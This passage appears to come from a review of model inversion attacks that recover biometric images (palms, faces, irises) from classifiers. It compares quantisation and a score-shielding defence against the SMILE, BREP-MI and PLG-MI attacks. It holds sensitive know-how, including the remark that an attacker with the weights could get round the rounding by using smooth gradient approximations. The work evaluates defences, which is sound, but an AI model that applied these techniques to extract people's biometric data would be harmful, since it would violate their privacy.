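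The results for query attacks have the same weakness, because Li and colleagues did not adapt SMILE to the defences, apart from dropping one step against MID. Small changes to a white-box attack multiplied its success against one defence by 6.6, so SMILE's 6% to 31% is better read as the minimum a determined attacker could recover.

### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantisation stores a network's weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, usually to save memory and time. It needs no retraining, so a company can apply it to a model it already runs. Liu and Zhu tested whether it also hinders inversion. These are their results for 50 palms, again counting only recoveries that an independent classifier confirmed:

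| Precision | Classifier's accuracy | Attack using scores | BREP-MI, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99% | 54% | 20% |
| 8 bits | 98% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 bits | 98% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 bits | 60% | 32% | 20% |

Lower precision was not reliably safer. For palms, going from 6 bits to 4 ruined the classifier and made both attacks slightly more successful, although the differences are small and each palm counts for two percentage points. Four bits hardly protected faces, where the score attack's success rate fell from 58% to 54%. For irises it fell from 91% to 34%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 95% to 21%.

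Liu and Zhu therefore designed a version of compression that gives more bits to the layers the task depends on most. It then adjusts the rounding to regain accuracy. Well-separated classes also help the attacker, so this step penalises moving the classes further apart than they were just after compression. With an average of about 4 bits, the score attack recovered 26% of palms instead of 54%, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%.

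Quantisation also blocked a white-box attack, PLG-MI, because rounding has no useful gradient. The rounding probably obstructs that attack without removing the information it needs. Liu and Zhu tune their own rounding by using a smooth approximation to compute gradients, and an attacker with the weights could do the same.

They also combined their method with the Stealthy Shield Defense, which adjusts the scores a finished model returns. BREP-MI recovered 66% of irises from the uncompressed classifier, 63% after compression to about 4.5 bits, and 37% once the shield was added. The shield lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. BREP-MI uses only labels, so the shield must have hindered it by changing some of them, which also explains the lower accuracy.
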